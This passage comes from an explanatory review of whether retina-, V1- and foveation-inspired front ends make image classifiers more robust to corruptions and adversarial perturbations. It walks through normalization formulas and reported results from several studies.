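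The eight variants also show why the VOneBlock's noise helps in some conditions and hurts in others. From the plain network to VOneResNet18s with no noise, noise at half the standard deviation, and full noise, accuracy under Gaussian pixel noise rises from 19.8% to 22.9%, 27.1% and 28.7%. Under fog it falls from 22.8% to 22.4%, 20.1% and 17.7%, and under reduced contrast it falls from 10.5% to 9.2%, 7.7% and 6.2%. The noise formula predicts this pattern. Noise with variance $\mu$ has size $1/\sqrt{\mu}$ relative to the signal, so it is worst when activations are weak, and fog and low contrast weaken them. Real neurons partly avoid this problem through divisive normalization. The VOneBlock has no such mechanism, and all eight variants and the ensemble did worse than the plain network on low-contrast images.

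## What do models of the retina and divisive normalization add?

The VOneBlock does not correct for poor light and low contrast. In animals, much of this correction happens before V1, in the retina and LGN. Cells there respond to differences between neighbouring points, discount the overall light level and become less sensitive when the surrounding contrast is high. Networks with a simulated retina gain two to three percentage points on corrupted Tiny ImageNet images, slightly more than networks with a simulated V1. It is much less clear that contrast control is the reason.

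### Centre-surround filtering and light adaptation

The difference of Gaussians used by Piper and colleagues in their 2025 model is

$$w(x,y) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{x^2+y^2}{r_c^2}\right) - \frac{k_s}{k_c}\exp\!\left(-\frac{x^2+y^2}{r_s^2}\right)$$

where $r_c$ and $r_s$ are the radii of the centre and the wider surround, and $k_s/k_c$ is the surround's peak strength relative to the centre's. The two bell curves have volumes $\pi r_c^2$ and $\pi r_s^2\,k_s/k_c$. When these are equal, a uniform patch of light produces no response, because the surround subtracts exactly what the centre adds. Very fine patterns produce little response either, since several light and dark stripes fit inside the centre and average out. The filter therefore passes a band of spatial frequencies in between.

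Light adaptation removes the effect of the light level. Piper and colleagues (2024) compute, for every pixel,

$$x_{\text{LA}} = \frac{x - \bar{x}}{\bar{x}}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is a weighted average of the brightness around it. Take a pixel of brightness 0.6 in surroundings that average 0.4. The output is 0.5. If the light dims by half, the values become 0.3 and 0.2 and the output is still 0.5, so the network receives the same picture at noon and at dusk (apart from camera noise and clipping).

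Fog is harder, because it blocks some of the light from the scene and adds light of its own. Suppose it halves every brightness and then adds 0.4. The pixel is now at 0.7 and its surroundings are at 0.6, so the output drops from 0.5 to about 0.17. Light adaptation can't undo this loss of contrast, which divisive normalization is meant to correct.

### How divisive normalization works

Hernández-Cámara, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2024), in *Why Divisive Normalization works in image segmentation?*, give the general form:

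$$y_k = \frac{z_k}{\left(\beta_k + \sum_s \gamma_{ks}\,|z_s|^{\alpha_s}\right)^{\epsilon_k}}$$

- $z_k$ is the unit's response before normalization, usually the output of a linear filter, and $y_k$ is its response afterwards.
- The sum runs over the unit's pool, which contains units at nearby positions or with other preferred patterns, and often the unit itself. The weight $\gamma_{ks}$ sets how strongly unit $s$ suppresses unit $k$.
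- $\beta_k$ is a positive constant that keeps the denominator away from zero. It also sets the level of activity at which normalization begins to matter.
- The exponents $\alpha_s$ and $\epsilon_k$ control how the pool combines its members and how strong the division is. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues set both to 1.

Imagine a pool of four units with linear responses of 8, 4, 2 and 2. Give each a weight of ¼, so that the pool's activity is their average, 4, and let $\beta = 0.5$. The first unit's normalized response is

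$$\frac{8}{0.5 + 4} = 1.78$$

Doubling the contrast of the image doubles all four linear responses, and the result is

$$\frac{16}{0.5 + 8} = 1.88$$

The input has doubled, while the output has risen by 6%. The first unit still responds twice as strongly as the second, so normalization preserves the pattern across the pool while keeping its overall strength nearly steady.

This works only when the pool is active enough. If the image is so faint that the four responses are one sixteenth as large, doubling the contrast raises the first unit by 50%, from 0.67 to 1.00. A smaller $\beta$ would correct faint images more fully, but it would also amplify their noise.

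Standard networks already have normalization layers, which do something different. Batch normalization computes

$$y = g\,\frac{z - m}{s} + b$$

where $g$ and $b$ are learned, and $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of a channel's activity. During training, these statistics come from the current batch of images. In use they are normally frozen, so the layer applies the same scaling to a foggy photograph as to a clear one. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, showed how much this matters. They re-estimated the statistics on a few corrupted images, 32 for instance, and robustness improved by a large margin without any retraining. This is a cheap rival to a biological layer, though it requires a sample of images with the same corruption.

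Layer normalization computes new statistics for each image, so it needs no such sample. In convolutional networks it typically pools over the whole image, so it can't brighten a hazy background without also changing the sharp foreground. In vision transformers it normalizes each image patch separately, which is closer to divisive normalization. *Neural Networks with Divisive normalization for image segmentation* (Hernández-Cámara, Laparra and Malo, 2022) illustrates local divisive normalization with a photograph of a forest fading into haze. Dividing by nearby activity strengthens the faint edges of the distant trees and weakens the strong edges of the near ones, so that both have similar amplitudes.

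### The RetinaBlock and EVNet

The RetinaBlock, a retinal front end by Piper and colleagues (2024), combines these operations in two parallel pathways named after two types of ganglion cell. Midget cells have small receptive fields and carry colour information. Parasol cells have larger receptive fields and do not carry colour information, and their responses rise more steeply with contrast at first but soon saturate.

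1. Both pathways start with light adaptation. The averaging window is 85 pixels wide, more than the 64-pixel image, so the "local" brightness covers much of the picture.
2. The midget pathway applies three difference-of-Gaussians filters that set one colour against another: red against green, green against red, and blue against yellow. The parasol pathway applies a single, larger filter without colour.
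3. The parasol pathway alone then divides its output by local contrast:

$$x_{\text{CN}} = \frac{x_{\text{DoG}}}{c_{50} + \sqrt{x_{\text{DoG}}^2 * w}}$$

Here $x_{\text{DoG}}$ is the filter's output, $*$ denotes averaging over a neighbourhood with the bell-shaped weights $w$, and $c_{50} = 0.3$ corresponds to $\beta$. With this value, doubling a local contrast of 0.1 raises the output by 60%, so the correction is mild at low contrast.

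The result is a four-channel image of the original size. The sizes and strengths of the filters are median values from recordings of macaque cells, and nothing in the block is trained. The midget filters respond best at 4.2 cycles per degree and the parasol filter at 1.0. The midget value is within the middle frequency band (2 to 5.6) that did well on corrupted images in the V1 experiments of Baidya and colleagues.

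A network that feeds this image straight into an ordinary back end is a RetinaNet (unrelated to the well-known object detector of that name). An EVNet, short for Early Vision Network, puts a VOneBlock in between, so that each Gabor filter reads one of the four retinal channels. Piper and colleagues left neural noise out of all these models. They trained each design four times on Tiny ImageNet with two back ends. The corrupted accuracies below are averages over the 15 corruption types, and the relative gains are the ones that the paper reports:

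| Back end and front end | Clean | Corrupted | Relative gain on corruptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet18, none | 58.0% | 22.0% | – |
| ResNet18, V1 | 57.4% | 24.3% | 10.3% |
| ResNet18, retina | 57.6% | 24.7% | 12.7% |
| ResNet18, retina and V1 | 55.7% | 26.0% | 18.1% |
| VGG16, none | 45.1% | 16.8% | – |
| VGG16, V1 | 43.1% | 17.3% | 2.8% |
| VGG16, retina | 43.7% | 19.1% | 13.7% |
| VGG16, retina and V1 | 43.6% | 20.4% | 20.7% |

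The retinal stage outperforms the V1 stage on both measures with both back ends, though only slightly with ResNet18. It is also more dependable, since the V1 stage barely works with VGG16. Using both stages gives the best corrupted accuracy but lowers clean accuracy by 2.3 points with ResNet18 and 1.5 with VGG16.

The stages interact differently in the two networks. With ResNet18, they add 2.3 and 2.7 points separately but only 3.9 together, so their benefits partly overlap. With VGG16, they add 0.5 and 2.3 points separately and 3.6 together, so the V1 stage becomes useful only when it follows a retinal stage. Piper and colleagues suggest that the retinal stage provides tolerance to changes in light and contrast, and the V1 stage to changes in position and polarity. That would explain why the gains accumulate, but not why they combine differently in the two networks.

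How much the front end helps depends on the back end, most clearly for blur. With ResNet18, the full EVNet's relative gain on blurred images is about 11%, the smallest among the four corruption categories with that back end. With VGG16, it is about 25%, the largest of the four. The front end is the same in both cases, so one can't say in general that it handles blur well or badly.

The retinal stage helps where the V1 model was weak. With ResNet18, it raises accuracy in fog from 20.7% to 24.3%, and it also raises accuracy when brightness or contrast changes. However, three of the retinal stage's four channels have no contrast normalization, so the table can't show how much that mechanism contributes.

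### Results on full-size images

The 2025 model by Piper and colleagues allows a more direct test, because they trained it on ImageNet and then removed its parts one at a time. Its retinal stage, the SubcorticalBlock, differs from the RetinaBlock in that both pathways normalize contrast, light adaptation uses the average brightness of the entire image, and the cells are noisy. They also chose the parameters differently, by showing the simulated cells drifting stripes, as a physiologist would, and searching for settings that reproduced six average properties of real LGN cells, such as the radii of centre and surround and the degree of saturation.

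With this retinal block and a VOneBlock in front of ResNet50, accuracy on corrupted images rose from 38.8% to 41.9%, while clean accuracy fell from 75.4% to 70.4%. Compared with using the VOneBlock alone, adding the retinal block raised accuracy on corrupted images by 1.5 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points, a much worse trade-off than on Tiny ImageNet.

The average hides large differences. Relative to the plain ResNet50, accuracy rose by 10.4 points on noise, 4.0 on digital distortions and 2.9 on blur, and fell by 5.5 on weather, from 36.1% to 30.6%. The V1 stage alone had lost 3.5 points on weather, so adding a model of light adaptation and contrast control made the network worse at snow, frost, fog and brightness taken together. On Tiny ImageNet, the EVNet with ResNet18 had gained about 4.5 points in the same category. Neural noise is the obvious suspect, since only the ImageNet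 models have it and it does the most damage to weak signals. Piper and colleagues didn't train an ImageNet version without any noise, so this remains a guess. (When they removed the noise from the retinal stage, they increased it in the V1 stage to compensate.)

The effects of removing other parts were:

| Model | Clean | Corrupted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete EVResNet50 | 70.5% | 41.9% |
| No midget-type pathway | 60.7% | 34.9% |
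| No parasol-type pathway | 70.3% | 42.2% |
| No light adaptation | 69.8% | 40.4% |
| No contrast normalization | 70.7% | 41.7% |
| No V1 stage | 71.6% | 42.7% |

Contrast normalization and the parasol pathway make almost no difference, even though contrast normalization is the part that should help most in fog. Light adaptation adds 1.5 points on corruptions. Removing the midget pathway greatly reduces accuracy on corruptions, but it also removes all colour and most fine detail, so clean accuracy collapses too. The table suggests that fixed colour-opponent filters at the right scale are useful and that light adaptation helps somewhat.

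If only one stage is used, the retinal stage is also the better choice on ImageNet. It reaches 42.7% accuracy on corrupted images, against 40.4% for the V1 stage, but loses 1.3 points of clean accuracy. Like the V1 stage, the full EVNet adds little to PRIME augmentation. It scores 0.6 points higher on corrupted images than a plain ResNet50 trained the same way, and its clean accuracy is 4 points lower.

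The front end makes the network classify more by shape, as people mostly do. Researchers test this with images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, and count how often the network's answer matches the shape. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the plain ResNet50 chose the shape 18.8% of the time, the V1 network 31.6% and the EVNet 48.9%. This shift does not necessarily explain the better robustness, because removing the midget pathway raised the preference for shape much further while accuracy on corrupted images fell by 7 points. A network can evidently prefer shape because it has lost information about texture, without becoming more robust.

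### Normalization layers tested by themselves

Contrast normalization may have failed in the EVNet because of its position in the network rather than the operation itself. Other experiments put normalization later in the network or trained its weights.

In *Implementing Divisive Normalization in CNNs Improves Robustness to Common Image Corruptions*, Cirincione and colleagues (2022) added a divisive normalization layer at the V1 stage of a VOneNet. The new network kept 99% of the base model's clean accuracy and showed a relative gain of 18% on corrupted images. The base model is a standard network with no V1 stage, so the 18% gain comes from both the Gabor filters and the normalization. Piper and colleagues found that a noise-free V1 stage alone gave a gain of about 10% with ResNet18. If the two set-ups are comparable, normalization accounts for somewhat under half of the 18% gain.

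*Divisive Feature Normalization Improves Image Recognition Performance in AlexNet* (Miller et al., 2022) found that divisive normalization improved AlexNet's image recognition, most strongly when combined with batch, group or layer normalization, so it isn't merely a substitute for these standard layers. Better recognition in general doesn't imply that the network copes better with corruption. Divisive normalization also gave the first layer's filters more power at short wavelengths, which correspond to fine patterns, where pixel noise does the most harm.

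The best evidence for the expected benefit comes from segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of a street scene with a category such as road, car or pedestrian. The score is intersection over union (IoU), the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, so a perfect score is 1. In 2022, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues trained a U-Net, a standard segmentation network, on clear daytime scenes and tested it on similar scenes with simulated fog. One normalization layer, applied to the raw pixels, raised the score in heavy fog from 0.39 to 0.42 but lowered it in lighter fog. Four layers spread through the first half of the network raised the heavy-fog score to 0.46 and helped in every condition. The researchers had predicted this. Normalizing pixels can correct colour and brightness, but fog mainly weakens textures, and a network can normalize its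 response to a texture only after it has filters that detect it. The same reasoning may explain why a single early stage of contrast normalization did so little in the EVNet.

The 2024 study by Hernández-Cámara and colleagues repeated the comparison over ten trainings of each network and added real night scenes and a second training set that included foggy images:

| Test images | Trained on clear days, plain | Trained on clear days, with normalization | Fog in training, plain | Fog in training, with normalization |
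| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear day | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Heavy fog | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Night | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.36 |

Normalization helps in every row. In the first two columns, the gain is larger in heavy fog (0.08) than on clear days (0.02), as the theory predicts. The four layers add only 1.8% more parameters, so extra capacity is unlikely to explain the gain. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues also compared each network's outputs for clear and foggy versions of the same scene. The overlap was 0.48 for the plain network and 0.61 for the normalized one, so the normalized network's predictions are more stable.

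The third column puts these gains in proportion. A plain network that has seen fog in training scores 0.77 in heavy fog, far above the 0.48 that normalization achieves without such training. It even does better at night, which neither training set contains. Normalization is worth having when one can't anticipate the conditions, but it recovers less than a quarter of what suitable training data does. (The night result rests on only 50 images.)

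The least encouraging test is the one in *Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture*. The mechanism there that raised accuracy on Tiny ImageNet-C by half a point was "tuned normalization":

$$x'_c = \frac{x_c}{1 + \sum_k p_k\, x_k}$$

The pool contains the other channels at the same position. The weights $p_k$ follow a bell curve centred on the channel halfway round the list from $c$, so that channel suppresses $c$ most. Training sets only the width of the curve. The standard deviations across three runs were 0.4 points without the mechanism and 0.6 with it, so the gain could be due to chance. The largest improvements were around one point, for pixelation, elastic distortion, defocus blur and brightness. Accuracy in fog stayed at 28.2%, and accuracy at low contrast rose from 12.5% to 12.8%.

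Centre-surround filters made almost no difference in the same experiment (a change of −0.1 points). These filters had trainable widths and acted on part of the output of convolutions inside the network. The RetinaBlock's filters are fixed and process the image before it reaches the rest of the network, so the network can't learn to bypass them. This may be why they had an effect and the trainable ones had almost none.

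### Push-pull inhibition

Some V1 cells receive two opposed signals. An edge of the preferred polarity, say light on the left and dark on the right, excites the cell, and the reverse pattern inhibits it. Physiologists call this push-pull inhibition. A push-pull layer for convolutional networks imitates it with pairs of filters:

$$r = \max(0,\, k * x) - \alpha \max(0,\, -k' * x)$$

where $k$ is a learned filter, $k'$ is an enlarged copy of it and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the inhibition. A clean edge of the right polarity drives the first term far more than the second. Random noise tends to drive both, so part of its effect cancels.

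The difference in size between the filters is essential because if $k'$ equals $k$ and $\alpha$ is 1, the formula reduces to $r = k * x$, an ordinary linear filter. Piper and colleagues use this reduction in their retinal models. They assume that cells preferring light centres and cells preferring dark centres are exact mirror images, so they leave out the rectification and the subtraction.

Since the second filter is a copy of the first, the layer has no additional weights to learn. *A Push-Pull Layer Improves Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that using it as the first layer of residual networks trained from scratch improved accuracy on noisy images and maintained accuracy on the originals. In *Visual response inhibition for increased robustness of convolutional networks to distribution shifts*, the layer also replaces convolutions in the first block of residual and densely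 connected networks.

Two researchers from this line of work have since carried the idea over to vision transformers, which have no such filters. A transformer cuts the image into patches, and each patch gathers information from all the others. It computes a score for each of them, positive or negative, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. In *Inhibited Self-Attention* (2026), van der Wal, Strisciuglio and Azzopardi compute a second set of weights from the same scores with their signs reversed, which they call softmin, and subtract it:

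$$\tilde{A}_{ij} = \max\left(A^{+}_{ij} - \alpha A^{-}_{ij},\; \epsilon\right)$$

Here $A^{+}$ is the softmax, $A^{-}$ is the softmin, $\epsilon$ is a tiny positive number, and $\alpha$ is the inhibition strength, which the network learns starting from 1. The network then rescales the weights to sum to 1. For four patches with scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, the ordinary weights are 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%. With inhibition at $\alpha = 1$, they become 88%, 12%, 0% and 0%, so the patch no longer collects small amounts of information from irrelevant places.

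In a small transformer trained on ImageNet, adding inhibition left clean accuracy almost the same (78.9% and 79.0%). Accuracy on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, toys and other renditions of objects, rose from 39.4% to 40.4%. The network also relied less on backgrounds. On a test with birds pasted onto the wrong habitat, accuracy for the hardest group, waterbirds on land, rose from 81.6% to 83.8%. Replacing the scenery behind objects lowered the average precision of a detector built on the transformer without inhibition from 38.2% to 37.5%, while the detector with inhibition stayed at 38.6%. On ImageNet-C, networks with inhibition had the lowest relative corruption error in every model family.

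These gains are small but come without a loss of clean accuracy, unlike those of the retinal and V1 front ends. However, they provide little evidence about whether copying V1 helps, because these methods keep only the general principle of subtracting an inhibitory signal from an excitatory one. Their signals represent whole patches and learned features rather than edges of opposite polarity.

### The gap-junction filter

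The largest robustness figures for any retinal model come from a filter based on the photoreceptors, the cells that first detect light. Gap junctions are electrical connections that let current flow directly between neighbouring cells. Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, simulate a grid with one photoreceptor per pixel, whose voltage $V_i$ obeys

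$$c_m \frac{dV_i}{dt} = -g_L (V_i - E_L) + \sum_j g_{\text{gap}}(V_j - V_i) + I_i$$

Here $I_i$ is the current that the pixel's brightness produces, and $c_m$ is the cell's capacitance. The first term on the right pulls the voltage back toward its resting level $E_L$ with strength $g_L$. The sum is the current through the gap junctions, which flows from cells at a higher voltage to neighbours at a lower one and so evens out their voltages.

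Setting the left side to zero shows what the filter does to a steady input with $n$ neighbours:

$$V_i = \frac{g_L E_L + I_i + g_{\text{gap}} \sum_j V_j}{g_L + n\, g_{\text{gap}}}$$

Each cell's voltage settles at a weighted mix of its own input and its neighbours' voltages. At the stronger of the two junction settings that Yue and colleagues studied (5 nanosiemens, against 1.4 for $g_L$), four neighbours supply 93% of the weight, so the filter mainly blurs the image. After 300 simulated milliseconds, the filter takes each cell's peak voltage, rescales these values to between 0 and 1, and passes them to an ordinary network as an image.

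Yue and colleagues tested the filter on greyscale CIFAR-10 images with three back ends. Under PGD with a budget of 0.03, or roughly 8/255, accuracy was 47.5% with ResNet50, 68.4% with VGG19 and 43.6% with Inception-V3. Two simpler ways of cleaning up the input, JPEG compression and using fewer grey levels, gave about 10%. Training the networks on images with random black and white pixels raised the filter's results to 83.1%, 69.1% and 85.0%, but helped the simpler methods little or made them worse. The ResNet50 and Inception-V3 results are close to the networks' accuracy of about 89% without an attack.

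The attacks behind those numbers computed their gradients without going through the filter, and they succeeded once Yue and colleagues let the gradients pass through it. The reported accuracies therefore measure how well the filter cleans up perturbations designed for a network without one. Although they are much higher than those of adversarial training, they don't show that a fixed filter with one adjustable setting is more robust.

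## Does sampling an image as the eye does make a network harder to fool?

The retinal and V1 front ends described so far apply the same filters at every point of the image, but the eye sees sharply only around the centre of gaze. Several groups have built this unevenness into networks to try to make them more robust. These networks resist small adversarial perturbations better than plain ones. But adversarial training works far better, and the foveated method with the largest gains also adds noise to its images.

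### How the eye samples a scene

Reddy, Pant and colleagues (2020), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness*, estimate that cones, the photoreceptors for colour and fine detail, are about 27 seconds of arc apart in the fovea. That is just close enough to record the finest stripes that the eye's optics let through, about 60 cycles per degree. (The first author also publishes as Manish Reddy Vuyyuru, the name later papers usually cite.) Cone density falls steeply with distance from the centre of gaze (eccentricity).

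The eye is usually said to sample an image unevenly because it can send the brain only a limited number of samples. *Emergence of foveal image sampling from learning to attend in visual scenes* (Cheung, Weiss and Olshausen, 2016) puts that number at about 300,000 for the human retina. At the finest spacing, these samples would cover a square only 5 degrees wide. If they were spread evenly over the whole visual field, each would cover a quarter of a degree, which is too coarse to read even the largest letters on an eye chart.

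The eye instead lets the spacing between samples grow roughly in proportion to eccentricity. If the spacing at eccentricity $r$ is $k(r + r_0)$, the number of samples along a line from the centre out to $r$ is

$$N(r) = \int_0^r \frac{dr'}{k(r' + r_0)} = \frac{1}{k}\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{r}{r_0}\right)$$

If $r_0$ is 1 degree, for example, the first degree gets about 15 times as many samples as the degree between 20 and 21. V1 keeps this imbalance by devoting a disproportionately large area to the centre of the visual field. Physiologists call this cortical magnification.

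Pramod and Deza (2026), in *Foveation*, sort the possible benefits of this arrangement into five hypotheses, the oldest being that it saves resources. The hypothesis about robustness is "biological regularization", the idea that seeing everything at varying sharpness keeps the visual system from relying on fragile detail. Their November 2026 review covers the field well, but they also argue in it that foveation is more than an accident of evolution, and Deza co-wrote several of the studies they review.

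### Warping and blurring

Engineers have two main ways to imitate this sampling. (A third replaces the periphery with matching texture, which the next section covers.)

Log-polar warping rearranges an image's pixels around a chosen fixation point. The program describes every location by its distance $r$ and angle $\theta$ from that point. It then fills a new, evenly spaced grid, whose axes are $\theta$ and $\log r$, by looking up each cell's matching place in the original image. The centre of the image takes up most of the new grid, while the edges shrink to a few cells. Enlarging an object around the fixation point only shifts it along the $\log r$ axis, and rotating it only shifts it along the $\theta$ axis.

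The warped image is so distorted that ordinary convolutions are poorly suited to it. *FOVI* (2026) avoids this problem by having each unit take input from its nearest sampling points instead of a square window. Reddy and colleagues keep a normal square image and change only each point's distance from the fixation point, so the result resembles a view through a fisheye lens.

Blurring leaves every pixel in place and removes detail instead. R-Blur, from Shah and Raj (2023), in *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*, works as follows:

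1. Add Gaussian noise to the image, to imitate the irregular firing of photoreceptors.
2. Make one colour copy and one grey copy.
3. Compute the eccentricity of each pixel, $e = \max(|x - x_f|, |y - y_f|)/W$, where $(x_f, y_f)$ is the fixation point and $W$ the width of the visual field. This measure gives square zones rather than round ones, which are faster to process.
4. Convert eccentricity to an estimated acuity $D(e)$, using one curve for colour vision and another for grey vision.
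5. Blur each copy with a Gaussian kernel whose standard deviation is $\sigma = \beta W(1 - D)$, with $\beta = 0.05$. On a 224-pixel image, $\sigma$ reaches about 11 pixels at the edges.
6. Mix the copies, weighting each by its acuity, so that the picture is sharp and colourful at the fixation point and grey and blurry far from it.

### Cropping is not foveation

Fixation, the choice of where to put the sharp centre, is separate from foveation, and a model can have either without the other. Many models in this literature have only fixation. They cut out a window, process it at uniform resolution and discard the rest. Pramod and Deza object that such models have a fovea but no periphery. They also distinguish foveation from the attention mechanism of transformers, which weights regions of an image that the model has already processed at full resolution.

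The earliest robustness result is about cropping. Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015), in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, attacked three ImageNet networks with an optimizer that looked for the smallest perturbation that would push the correct label out of the network's top five guesses. They then cropped the attacked image to the object, using a box that a person had drawn. The figures are top-5 accuracies:

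| | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole image, no attack | 78.4% | 87.4% | 85.4% |
| Whole image, attacked | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Same attack, then crop to the object | 78.0% | 83.1% | 82.6% |
| Attack computed on the crop | 1.8% | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| Same attack, then a slightly shifted crop | 76.8% | 83.3% | 81.5% |

Luo and colleagues explain the recovery by treating the network as roughly linear for small changes around a recognized object. If $T$ is the crop and $w$ the network's local weights, the score of the attacked image splits into two parts:

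$$f(T(x + \delta)) \approx w \cdot T(x) + w \cdot T(\delta)$$

The network has learned to recognize objects at many positions and sizes, so cropping barely changes the first term. It has had no such training on perturbations, so moving or enlarging $\delta$ disrupts its precise alignment with $w$ and shrinks the second term.

The fourth row shows the limit of this defence. An attacker who knows the crop succeeds almost every time, and the defender recovers only by switching to another crop afterwards. An attacker could prepare for that switch by averaging gradients over many possible crops. The perturbations were also the smallest that worked, which makes them easy to disrupt. Cropping to the object raised AlexNet's accuracy from 11.7% to 54.0%, still far from a full recovery, when the perturbations changed each pixel by an average of 5.3 out of 255.

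Mukherjee, Ibrayev and Roy (2024), in *On Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Active Vision Systems*, tested two newer models that look at a series of crops, GFNet and FALcon. They used only transfer attacks, in which the attacker computes the perturbation on a different network. PGD perturbations computed on a ResNet34 with a budget of 8/255 left a plain ResNet50 with 31.5% accuracy, FALcon with 49.8% and GFNet with 57.8%. Transfer attacks can make a network look much more robust than it is. At a budget of 0.005, Reddy and colleagues' retinal network kept 93% accuracy against transferred perturbations but 56% against ones computed on the network itself. GFNet processes its crops at 96×96 pixels, and Mukherjee and colleagues attribute part of its advantage to this low resolution.

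### Retinal sampling with several fixations

Reddy and colleagues compared four versions of ResNet-18 on 320×320 ImageNet pictures. One was the plain network. The "coarse fixations" network averaged its outputs over five ordinary crops, and the "retinal fixations" network averaged them over five fisheye views centred on different points. The "cortical fixations" network imitated the range of receptive-field sizes in V1. At each of five points, it took crops 40, 80, 160 and 240 pixels wide, resized them all to 40×40 and sent them through separate branches.

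The second network is a valuable control because it averages over several views without foveation. Most of the attacks were on ImageNet10, a subset of ten visually distinct categories such as giant panda and great white shark. For budgets up to 0.02 (about 5/255), the two biological networks beat the better of the two controls by roughly 0 to 30 percentage points, depending on the attack. In one series, the retinal network scored 84% at a budget of 0.005, 60% at 0.01, 24% at 0.02 and 1% at 0.05. That series was lenient, because an attack succeeded only if it pushed the correct label out of the top three.

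The retinal network lost no clean accuracy on the full ImageNet, which is unusual in this field. It scored 62.9%, compared with 61.3% for a network given ordinary crops, 59.5% for the plain network and 56.3% for the cortical network. On CIFAR-10, the retinal and cortical networks were both clearly less robust than an adversarially trained network. They passed several checks for gradient masking, though most of the attacks ran for only five steps.

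### R-Blur under attack and under corruption

Shah and Raj retested the retinal warp alongside R-Blur, using a stronger attack: 25 steps of one of the self-adjusting versions of PGD in AutoAttack. Both foveated networks averaged their outputs over five fixation points, which a model of human gaze chose for each image. The attack column averages over several small budgets, the largest being 0.008 (about 2/255) in the ∞-norm. The results on ImageNet were:

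| | Clean | Corrupted | White-box attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain ResNet | 70.3% | 33.6% | 0.1% |
| Five randomly rotated, shifted and sheared views | 68.3% | 30.8% | 2.0% |
| Retinal warp | 67.7% | 32.5% | 2.2% |
| V1 front end (VOneBlock) | 68.7% | 35.8% | 11.9% |
| R-Blur | 60.5% | 39.0% | 17.2% |
| Adversarial training | 61.3% | 34.2% | 43.5% |

Here the retinal warp adds about two points under attack, no more than averaging over five randomly transformed views. The stronger attack and the different dataset may each explain much of the difference from the earlier study. It is harder to push an image into one of nine very different categories than into one of 999, many of them similar. On Ecoset, which has photographs in 565 everyday categories, the warp did slightly better than the random views, with 4.5% against 3.6%.

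R-Blur is the most robust of the biological methods in both columns, but adversarial training gives about two and a half times its accuracy under attack and lowers clean accuracy about as much as R-Blur does. The attack was also handicapped because Shah and Raj computed the fixation points on the clean images and kept them fixed. They therefore did not test whether a perturbation could move those points to uninformative parts of the image.

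On corrupted images, R-Blur gains 5.4 points over the plain network and 4.8 over the adversarially trained one, but it loses 9.8 points on clean images. The same kind of assumed line as before, drawn through the plain network, predicts about 24.7% accuracy on corrupted images for a network with R-Blur's clean accuracy of 60.5%, so R-Blur's effective robustness is about 14 points. Most of that offsets its lower clean accuracy, as with VOneNet, but its 5.4-point gain over the plain network is several times larger than VOneNet's gain on ImageNet.

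Shah and Raj left Gaussian noise and Gaussian blur out of the corruption test because R-Blur itself applies both. The test still included three other kinds of noise and four of blur, and R-Blur did especially well on noise. It is hard to credit foveation with that result, because training on noise is already known to help with corruptions, and the table has no network trained on noise alone.

### FoveaTer

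Jonnalagadda, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *FoveaTer*, moved foveation inside the network. Convolutional layers first turn the image into a 14×14 grid of feature vectors. The model keeps a 3×3 block around the fixation point and averages the rest over larger blocks, 5×5 and then 7×7, so a transformer processes 22 vectors instead of 196. To choose its next fixation, the model adds the transformer's current attention to half of the attention accumulated earlier and picks the highest value among places it hasn't visited. It keeps the sharp central vectors from earlier fixations available.

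With five fixations, FoveaTer reached 76.3% on ImageNet, against 81.9% for the same network at full resolution. A version that stops looking once it is confident scored 75.3% and processed 76% more images per second. (Pramod and Deza report an 8% improvement in accuracy for FoveaTer. The figure is actually the relative loss, from 81.9% to 75.3%.)

Under a ten-step PGD attack, FoveaTer consistently did better than the full-resolution network. Jonnalagadda and colleagues plot these results but don't tabulate them, and they didn't test a network with evenly averaged features, so the advantage could come from averaging itself rather than from averaging unevenly. FoveaTer also chooses fixations by taking the location of a maximum, which passes no useful gradient back to the image. An ordinary PGD attack therefore can't use gradients to shift the fixations, so the model may look more robust than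 it is.

### Blur, averaging or uneven sampling?

The noise added during training matters more to R-Blur than any of these three components. Shah and Raj removed the method's components one at a time on Ecoset-10, the ten largest Ecoset categories, where the full method raised accuracy under attack from near zero to 45%. Removing the noise lowered accuracy most, followed by removing the uneven blur, the multiple fixations and the loss of colour. This fits the ImageNet results above, where the only biological methods to exceed 3% accuracy under attack, the V1 front end and R-Blur, both add noise.

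Foveation does seem to add some robustness of its own. Shah and Raj ran each of 200 test images through the network with 100,000 different samples of noise and used a statistical test to find how far an attacker could change the image without changing the most common answer. This guarantee holds against any attack, but it applies to the vote over noisy copies rather than to a single run of the network. An R-Blur network trained without noise kept more than half of the certified accuracy of one trained with it. On ImageNet, R-Blur with noise also beat a network trained on noisy but otherwise normal images by over ten points when the test noise was double the training level, though it did slightly worse when the two levels matched. Any blur would be expected to provide some of this advantage, because blurring averages noise away.

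As a control, Shah and Raj blurred the whole image evenly with a standard deviation of 10.5 pixels. This lowered clean accuracy and barely improved accuracy under attack, which they take as evidence that the blur has to be uneven. But 10.5 pixels is close to the maximum that R-Blur uses at the edge of the image, so the control destroys detail everywhere. A mild even blur would have been a fairer comparison.

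Their own results suggest that a mild blur might do well. Raising $\beta$ above 0.01 made little difference to accuracy or robustness, and at that value $\sigma$ is at most about 2.2 pixels. A Gaussian blur multiplies the contrast of stripes that repeat every $\lambda$ pixels by

$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/\lambda^2}$$

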